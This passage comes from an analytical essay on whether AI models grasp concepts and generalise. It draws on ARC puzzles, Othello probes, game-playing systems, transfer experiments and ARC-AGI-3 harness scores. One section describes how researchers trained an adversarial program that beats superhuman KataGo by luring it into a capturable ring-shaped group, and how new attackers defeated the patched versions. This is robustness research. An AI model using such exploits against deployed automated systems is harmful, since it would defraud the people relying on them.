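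When the models had to work from pictures, their scores fell sharply, and o3 got only 29.2% even with Python. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the problems. It had often grasped the rule but failed to produce the correct grid, for instance because it misjudged the grid's size. Scores can therefore underestimate a model's grasp of concepts, as well as overestimate it when the model relies on a shortcut.

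Newer models have since surpassed all three. The study's method remains useful because the same doubt applies to any newer model judged only on its final answers.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Teachers often accept a clear definition as a sign that a student has understood. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. A model might define a concept perfectly and still misuse it. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

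To look for it, they chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and asked seven models to define them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging whether an example fitted, producing an example under certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. They failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. They misjudged about 27.5% of the examples they were shown, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that pure guessing counts as 1.

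In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues measured this kind of incoherence by having models produce examples and later judge them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, which reasons at length, scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test, in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers.

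The study's main weakness is that it doesn't report how often people fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. Some of the mistakes look inhuman. But for the psychological concepts, the models had to find biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might easily disagree with an expert about such a post. Feynman's students in Brazil could also state a law perfectly but not apply it, so a gap between definition and use isn't unique to machines.

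### Repetitions on models of 2026

The seven models in that study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are out of date. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closest to repeating it on newer models. It applied the idea to the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

A model that has grasped a puzzle's rule should be able to do more than fill in one grid. So the models also had to write a program that carried out the rule, tell correct examples from corrupted ones, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. They scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five of these extra tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Gemini and Claude did about equally well on the ordinary puzzles,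 but Gemini passed all five tasks 58% of the time and Claude 38%. On 50 new puzzles the team designed by hand, no model passed all five more than 8% of the time.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, because failures add up over the five uses as they do over the steps of a job. A model that succeeded at each use 85% of the time, independently, would succeed at all five only about 44% of the time. The team also tested whether the failures show a gap between different uses of a rule or just general unreliability, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything the first time. Trying each of the five uses once more exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%. The difference was statistically significant but only about five points, so most of the failures would have turned up if the researchers had asked the same kind of question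 repeatedly.

Each question also began a new session, so the model had to work out the rule again every time. When it wrote a correct program and then misjudged an example, it may have failed to find the rule the second time, rather than finding it and misapplying it. Either failure would be a problem for an employer, because an accountant who classifies a contract correctly one day and wrongly the next is unreliable.

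The models mostly ran on low reasoning effort, so these scores may understate what they could do. Stronger models have also appeared since. The researchers checked that the new puzzles were solvable, but they didn't measure how often people can manage all five uses. Many people who would easily solve the puzzles couldn't write the program.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested consistency more directly. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids that follow the same rule. The best of their models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

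If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten for about 1% of the puzzles, not 23%. So it seems to have found the full rule for some puzzles and only part of it for many others. It did well on some spatial concepts, such as "center" (83%), and poorly where it had to compare or count, as in "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%).

Mondorf and colleagues chose to test only models whose weights anyone can download, so we can't tell from their results how the leading commercial models would do. They also found that a tiny network, trained from scratch on these puzzles, fully solved 2% of them when it had three demonstrations of each and 58% when it had 24. Its main problem was inferring the rule from so few examples, an ability that ARC is partly meant to test.

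### Reading a network's internal state

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger language models would stop making silly mistakes, because he thought they lacked a "world model", an internal representation of how things are arranged and affect one another. Aaronson, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, replied that people would know vastly more by the end of the decade, once larger models had either developed such representations or failed to. Researchers had already begun to look for these representations directly.

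The usual tool is a probe. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ, which make up its internal state. To test whether this state contains a certain fact, such as whether a sentence is about the past, researchers run the network on thousands of sentences for which they already know the answer. They record the numbers and train a very simple predictor, the probe, to predict the answer from them. The probe is often a single unit like those in the network, with its own weights, and it outputs the probability that the sentence is about the past. If it also does well on new sentences, the information was in the internal state. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself.

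A famous use of the method involved the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must turn over one or more lines of the opponent's discs, so which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move using only lists of earlier moves. It was never shown a board or the rules. Using probes, the researchers could still tell from the network's internal state which squares were empty and which held discs of either colour. When they altered the internal state as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

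This is good evidence against the idea that a system trained on sequences can only learn which symbols tend to follow which. The alteration is the most important part of the evidence, because a probe alone cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes often find several versions of the same information and cannot show which one the network relies on.

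Vafa and colleagues tested instead what a network carries over to new tasks. They trained networks on 20 million Othello games, then gave them small sets of new examples in which each board position had a random label, and checked how the networks labelled other games. A network that represents games as board positions should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. A network of the type used in language models scored 0.70 out of 1 on this, the same as one that had never trained on Othello. The trained network was worse than the untrained one at telling different positions apart. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong one, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one, so the network had recovered little more of the board than it needed to predict legal moves.

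This is consistent with the earlier result. Othello-GPT's internal board affected its next move, which was all its training required. A person with a concept of the board could also say who was winning or whether black held more of the edge. The networks had gained much less of that flexibility.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment is about planets. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to much else besides:

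F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them; G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also discover Newton's law of gravitation on its own.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions became extremely accurate, even for systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true forces for 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. This should have been easy if the network already represented the masses and distances that determine the force, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it on the forces in a larger set of systems and used a program to search for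 a formula that fit the results. The program found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When the same program analysed a predictor that had been given the masses and distances, it recovered Newton's law every time.

So excellent prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying concept. But the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit followed Kepler's ellipses, and the network could predict positions well without any notion of force. The network was also small and was trained only on coordinates, whereas a large language model is trained on thousands of explanations of Newton's law.

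The network's design mattered too. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its structure did recover the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why forces failed to emerge in the original experiment and warns that researchers often define "world model" vaguely.

### Concepts inside larger models

Recent studies have looked inside much larger networks. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read a puzzle's three demonstrations. They checked whether these states were more alike for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two that required different operations. In one of the middle layers, they were more alike 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The pattern held even when the puzzles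 with the same operation came under different ConceptARC headings.

To check whether the result came from puzzles looking alike, the researchers compared only puzzles with similar grids. The figure fell only slightly, to 71.6%, while the visual features alone gave about 60%. The model therefore seems to represent "move this" or "recolour this" in a somewhat general way. It represented ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", less distinctly, at 64.5%. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation, since they didn't alter the model's internal states to see whether its answers changed.

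A study by Anthropic looked at causes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the table of numbers

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ

in which each entry gives how fast an output yᵢ changes when an internal number hⱼ changes slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens averages such effects on the model's later words over many contexts. If a pattern of activity regularly makes the model more likely to mention spiders, say, the lens reads that pattern as the concept of a spider, even at a moment when the model is writing about something else.

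Gurnee and colleagues found a set of such concepts in the intermediate layers. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain, where a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Two of the scientists who developed that theory, Dehaene and Naccache, wrote one of the invited outside commentaries, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

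The question in their title is about conscious understanding. The finding matters for functional understanding because it links concepts inside a large model to the model's later output, which an ordinary probe does not do. It is weaker evidence that the model uses those concepts well, because a model may be ready to name a concept without being able to apply it. The study comes from the company that makes the model, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

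### Real concepts, a patchwork or imitation

Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of ConceptARC, its 2025 follow-up and PotARCin, describes current AI as having "jagged intelligence". In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she writes that a person's skill at one kind of task can often predict their ability at similar tasks. A client who has seen an accountant deal sensibly with three odd contracts can reasonably trust her with a fourth. Mitchell argues that such trust is misplaced with AI systems, which do extremely well until they fail, often without warning.

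One of her examples is an arithmetic problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The size of those five doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant remarks like this. In an older example, a network learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly from rulers, which doctors had placed beside malignant lesions more often than benign ones.

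Mitchell concludes that if models have any internal picture of the world, it isn't like ours. But both examples involve systems that are no longer the best, and her essay gives no error rates for the leading models of 2026. PotARCin does support her claim that newer models still have odd inconsistencies.

The experiments are consistent with at least three views. The models may have real concepts but apply them unreliably. They may have a patchwork of rules that each work in a limited range of cases. Or they may only be imitating their training data.

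Imitation explains some successes. Mitchell mentions that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. But imitation is a poor explanation of why Othello-GPT represents the board internally, since the lists of moves it was trained on never show the board. It is also a poor explanation of a 92.5% score on ARC-AGI-2, unless the training data contained close copies of the test puzzles. It also doesn't explain why Qwen's internal states group puzzles by operation even when the grids look different.

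The view that models have real concepts fits those findings better. But someone who has a concept can normally use it in more than one way, and the models of 2026 often failed when they had to. Defenders of the view can answer that much of this was ordinary unreliability, as the repeated trials with GPT-5.4 suggest. Unreliability does not explain the rule about the second-smallest rare number, however, because that rule was a different concept from the intended one and would have failed on other rows.

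A patchwork of heuristics explains the most evidence. It would explain why Qwen solved at least one grid in nearly every puzzle but all ten in fewer than a quarter, why the Othello networks represented just enough of the board to find a legal move, and why the orbit network seemed to follow a different law in every sample. Vafa and colleagues cite two other studies, of networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic, that found "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model. However, the evidence is strongest for small networks trained on a single kind of data, and it may not apply to models trained on a large part of everything people have written.

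There is also no sharp line between a patchwork and a concept. If the partial rules cover more and more cases and agree where they overlap, it eventually makes no practical difference which we call them. People's concepts have gaps too, and most of these studies lack a proper human comparison, so nobody knows how much patchier the models' concepts are than an ordinary professional's.

Unless the evidence is read as pure imitation, some of these systems have at least part of functional understanding, so a sceptic can no longer argue that digital computers are incapable of it. A sceptic can still argue that their understanding will stay too patchy for professional work. A gap between machines and people that persisted across successive generations of models on the same consistency test would support that argument, but none of these studies has tracked successive generations in this way.

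## Whether success at games and narrow tasks extends to general ability

The milder sceptical case includes the premise that success at games and other narrow tasks shows no progress towards conceptual understanding. Whether that is right depends on what we expect the success to lead to. The program that mastered a game might also do well at other tasks, which would be transfer. If it doesn't, engineers might still be able to train a new one for another task by the same method. Even if neither happens, the success might give researchers ideas, tools or money that bring the field nearer to a general system.

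People who argue about whether a chess program "means anything" often have different possibilities in mind. The program itself might be good at other work without further training. It might only play chess, but the method used to build it might work just as well for other tasks. Or the method might work only for chess, but the program's fame might lead a government to fund research that produces more general systems decades later.

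A reusable method might be enough to fulfil the prediction about white-collar jobs, because separate copies of the system may learn separate jobs. The same method could train one copy to do accounting and another, from scratch, to do contract law, as long as each copy could learn from the examples and practice that the real job offers.

### Deep Blue and Watson

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips its engineers had designed for chess. It looked several moves ahead along each line of play, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards to find the move that left it best off against the strongest replies. The engineers, with help from grandmasters, had chosen the thousands of features that went into the scoring, such as the safety of the king.

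The program did nothing else. It couldn't even play draughts, so there was no transfer at all. The method was more general, because searching ahead works for many games if someone writes a new scoring rule, but it broke down on Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player has about 250, so looking four moves ahead means examining

35⁴ ≈ 1.5 million positions in chess

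250⁴ ≈ 3.9 billion positions in Go

and nobody knew how to write a good scoring rule for Go anyway. What the field mainly learned from Deep Blue was that a machine can play chess at the highest level without general intelligence, which many people had doubted.

Watson, another IBM system, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It looked more promising because the clues were in ordinary English and could be about anything. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one with many small programs, and buzzed if its confidence was high enough. It also made a mistake that no human champion would make, answering "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities".

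IBM then tried to apply the technology to cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents showing that a related product, Watson for Oncology, had recommended unsafe and incorrect treatments. Its trainers had relied heavily on invented cases instead of real patients' records.

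A quiz clue has one short answer, which usually appears somewhere in the stored text, and the host says at once whether it is right. A cancer doctor has to weigh a messy patient record and may not learn for years whether she chose well. Watson's failure in cancer care is an imperfect test of its method, since IBM rebuilt much of the system and gave it little real data to learn from. Still, it is a good reason not to expect that a method that works with quick, clear feedback will also work without it, and a lot of office work is more like treating cancer patients than answering quiz clues.

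### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo replaced the hand-written scoring rule with neural networks. One suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. The first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, then improved by self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, argued that AlphaGo represented more general progress than Deep Blue because its techniques were general-purpose. Shortly before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Brundage gave some reasons to discount this in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. The team had 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, and had designed by hand some of the features that the search used. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program, and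 extra hardware alone was enough to take AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength.

In 2017 DeepMind answered part of this objection with AlphaZero, which applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without using human games or hand-designed knowledge of strategy.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each legal move, together with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At first both are worthless. To choose a move, the program runs several hundred simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

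Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the program's average estimated result for the move so far, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has Q = 0.10 and p = 0.5, and the program has already tried it 80 times, so it scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has a lower average, Q = 0.05, and p = 0.2, but the program has tried it only 4 times, so it scores 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/5 = 0.45. The program therefore looks at B next, which keeps it from settling on the first good move it finds.

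When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the game's result from there, and the program updates Q for each move that led to it. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.

The search also supplies the training data. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own because the search has looked ahead. When the game ends, the result z is 1, 0 or −1. Training then changes the weights to reduce

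(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

The squared part shrinks as the network's estimates get closer to the real results. The rest shrinks as its initial move probabilities get closer to those the search produces by looking ahead. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

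AlphaZero still didn't transfer what it learned from one game to another. It trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, and the chess network couldn't play shogi. In FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, a conversation with Erik Larson, the interviewer made this point by comparing a chess-playing AI with a human chess master, who would soon play shogi well.

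The method, however, was reusable, at least for games. But AlphaZero needed exact rules so that it could play millions of games quickly, and each game had an indisputable result. A tax adviser can't try a thousand versions of an argument on the same judge and count how often each wins. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned for itself to predict what its moves would lead to, and it mastered Atari video games as well as board games, but it too needed a score and a lot of practice.

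Observers disagreed about what these successes meant for AI. Aaronson wrote in *Quickies* in 2017 that ten years earlier, it had been far from obvious that faster computers and more data would make known methods work so well on so many problems, including learning Go without human games. He thought intellectual honesty required people to change their views of AI. Brundage had been more cautious. He said researchers had found general ways to build *narrow* systems, but that this didn't imply much progress towards general ways to build *general* ones. Building general systems would require transfer between tasks, where as of 2016 there had been no breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

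### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Even within Go, one program's superhuman skill did not extend to every kind of position. KataGo, a free program that had learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, was stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well.

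In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker beat KataGo by leading it to build a ring-shaped group and then slowly surrounding the ring. Most experienced players would see the danger, but KataGo played as if the group were safe until it was too late to save it. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program, without a computer's help during play.

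KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, along with two others: training KataGo against a series of new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against each repaired program, it found a way to win, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

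A program can be far better than people on average and still misjudge a position that an amateur would get right. This is evidence against assuming that superhuman performance reflects a sound grasp of the underlying concept, in this case when a group is alive. It is weaker evidence of how often a program will fail in ordinary use, because the attacker needed a huge number of practice games to find the weakness, and KataGo's normal opponents almost never stumbled on it. Only a few of an accountant's clients look for ways to trick her, but a fraudster who found such a weakness in an automated auditor could use it against every company that had bought the same system.

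### Larson's claim that narrow success is not progress

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson argues that narrow successes bring AI no nearer to general intelligence because they depend on induction. He told FARSIGHT that induction can't handle novelty, because it is based on earlier observations. The New Atlantis quotes his description of games as "a kind of bell-curve world", where the best moves are the ones that most often lead to wins. He says that Manhattan is not a scaled-up version of Atari or Go. He doesn't think general intelligence in a machine is impossible, since nature has already produced it in people, but he thinks that more successes of the present kind won't supply the missing ability, abduction.

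The Go record only partly fits Larson's thesis. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo astonished the commentators with a move that it estimated a human would play about one time in ten thousand. It had not copied a common pattern from human games, so learning from examples can produce something new when combined with search and self-play. But the ring trap supports Larson, because KataGo failed when an opponent led it into positions that were rare in its own practice.

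Language models are a harder test of Larson's view, because a single model can do many kinds of task. He told FARSIGHT in about 2022 that a language model wouldn't grasp the difference between him riding a horse and a horse riding him, because it had no sense of how the parts of a sentence combine. Current models explain that difference without trouble.

The origin of these models is also evidence that success at narrow tasks can bring general ability nearer. Almost all of them use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and tested mainly on translation. The best translation system of 2017 could do nothing but translate, yet the transformer design later worked for text of every kind, and then for images and sound. Reinforcement learning, which researchers had refined on games for decades, later became a standard way to train language models to reason.

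Still, nobody could have predicted this from the translation scores alone. Deep Blue was at least as impressive in its day, and its design did not lead to a more general system. Larson was right that a narrow success is poor evidence by itself that a general system is near, although he was wrong that narrow successes never help.

His defenders can also question how general language models are. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded to run his puzzle tests, argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they learned enough about it in training and their answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions. The paper also argues that a model's reasoning is tied to what it knows in a way that human reasoning isn't, and that its breadth comes from separate training in many fields. The claim about humans seems too strong,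 since most people reason badly in fields they know nothing about. But if the rest is right, a model could look general for years and still fail when a job required it to work out something new.

Researchers can check whether success at games and narrow tasks extends to general ability by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another, or by giving it a task that nobody could have trained it on.

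### Training on games and testing on mathematics

Two 2025 experiments looked for transfer directly. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a two-player game with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself and wrote out its reasoning before every move. The only reward came at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

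Some seats at the table are better than others, because the player who moves first at noughts and crosses has an advantage. So Liu and colleagues compared each reward R with b, the running average for that game and that seat, and trained on the difference:

A = R − b

If the first player wins so often that b is 0.6, another win for the first player counts for only 0.4, while a loss counts for −1.6. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 rounds of training, and the benefits disappeared.

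The researchers then gave the models eight standard tests, mostly in mathematics, though the training had included no similar problems. The average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and that of a larger model from the same family rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. On one of the tests, a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, the smaller model improved from 9.6% to 19.7%, which is about three more problems.

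When the smaller model learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model, its average reached only 39.7%, so about half of the gain seems to have required playing the games, not just reading good play. Training against a fixed opponent also did worse than self-play, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, which was most of the improvement.

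Liu and colleagues found habits in the written reasoning that occurred in both the games and the mathematics, such as splitting a problem into cases. A poker player who holds the queen must consider separately the cases where her opponent has the king and where he has the jack. The same habit helps with a problem about odd and even numbers.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, did something similar with a model that can read images. They trained it on a version of Snake with two competing snakes, and on a puzzle in which it had to say whether an object had turned by 90° or 180°. Its scores on illustrated mathematics problems rose, on average by more than those of a comparable model trained on mathematics itself. Snake, which takes place on a grid, helped most with problems about coordinates, and the rotation puzzle helped most with angles and lengths.

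The same model nearly doubled its total score on seven Atari games it hadn't trained on, from 1,253 to 2,251. It improved at five games, did no better at Pong, and got worse at Breakout. The total overstates the improvement because 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man, which awards more points than the other games.

In both experiments, training on one kind of task improved scores on another, which is real transfer, but it is less clear what the models learned. Their original training included a great deal of mathematics, so the games may mainly have taught them to use abilities they already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that an earlier Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained about 21 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, while models from other families gained little. This makes large gains in Qwen models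 hard to interpret. In the SPIRAL experiments, a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points. But if any training would have helped Qwen, it's hard to see why self-play helped so much more than playing a fixed opponent.

The Snake training was also closer to mathematics than it sounds. Xie and colleagues gave the model instructions, written by another AI system, to do things like calculate the distance along the grid to the nearest apple. These instructions affected its mathematics results.

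The transfer was also between similar tasks. A game of poker and a competition problem are both short, self-contained and easy to mark. Neither experiment tested whether a model that had played poker became better at noticing that a contract doesn't specify whose thermometer reading counts.

### One number behind many benchmarks

Another argument for general ability in language models comes from statistics. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, including ones that seem to have little in common. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues gave each model a single number for its capability, C, and gave each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

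score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose α is 1.5 for two benchmarks, an easy one with D = 1 and a hard one with D = 3. A model with C = 2 should score 82% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. A successor with C = 3 should score 95% and 50%. Researchers can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. The method was meant for tracking progress over time, and it would be little use if models' strengths in different subjects varied independently.

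Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. The similarity may suggest, but does not prove, that AI models have a general intelligence too, and that it is rising.

Steven Pinker, who defends *g* as a measure of differences between people, thinks it is irrelevant to AI. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange published by Aaronson, he points out that statisticians can always extract a single factor from a set of scores that rise and fall together. A consumer magazine can give each car an overall rating, and cars with better engines often have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works.

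Money is the obvious explanation for cars, and it may be the explanation for AI too. If training in programming never helped with legal drafting, or the reverse, a company that spent $100 million on training data for each would still have a model that was better at both than a company that spent $1 million on each. Across many companies of different sizes, one number would predict both scores very well, even though there was no transfer. Time has the same effect. Older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies, though neither causes the other. Similarly, newer models have had more computing power and more data of every kind.

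To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to change one thing and hold the others fixed, as the game experiments did. Those experiments suggest that at least some of the common factor is a shared ability to reason in steps, but they don't show how much. The factor is also calculated from benchmark scores, and benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that someone could write down and mark, so it may not apply to the parts of a job that can't be written down and marked.

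Aaronson used a historical comparison to answer Pinker's wider doubts about combining every ability in one machine. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect a single device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do hard calculations, when each of these was hard enough by itself. The objection would have been sound as practical advice to engineers of the time, but wrong as an argument that such a device could never exist.

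### ARC-AGI-3 and games that no system has seen

If models are general only because their developers have trained them on almost everything, they should fail at new tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test this with new video games.

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and then sees what changes. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 others private.

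The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap for systems that do better than the human. A system that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that finishes only the first can get at most 6.7%.

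The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore much better than an average person's.

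When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Sceptics had a strong case at that point, because models that could write software and pass professional exams scored below 1% on games that many people finish in under ten minutes.

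Then the scores rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the summer, and in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the same private set. On another version of the test, Astra got 99.9%.

### Why Astra has two scores

The two versions use the same games and model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and it determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it can remember.

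The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model keeps only the notes it writes down, and the rest of its reasoning disappears after each move. The other harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing context, the text that the model can take into account. This system preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and, when the record gets too long, replaces it with a summary.

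OpenAI had already studied these settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that under the official harness the model had to work out the game again at every move, and could no longer access its earliest moves once the record reached 175,000 characters. When its reasoning was preserved and the record summarised, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran both of Astra's tests itself. Even at the lowest setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's system, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness.

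The gap shows that much of what looked like an inability to learn was an inability to remember. If we tested a new bookkeeper by taking away her papers every minute and letting her keep only one page of notes, a bad result would tell us more about her note-taking than her bookkeeping. An employer would let her keep the papers. The 99.9% is therefore the more relevant figure for the prediction about jobs, because it describes the model as a customer could use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can turn on the features in question.

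Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. As The Next Web points out, the proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still about an eightfold increase. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, by deciding for itself what to write down. That seems reasonable to expect of a general intelligence, but human workers don't have to meet an equivalent standard.

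A harness can also be a way of cheating, because researchers can build some of the skill into it. Early in the project, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of these raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The harness helped only where the researchers' ideas fit the game. OpenAI's system contains no advice about games and is the same one it uses in its ordinary products, so this objection is much weaker against Astra's result.

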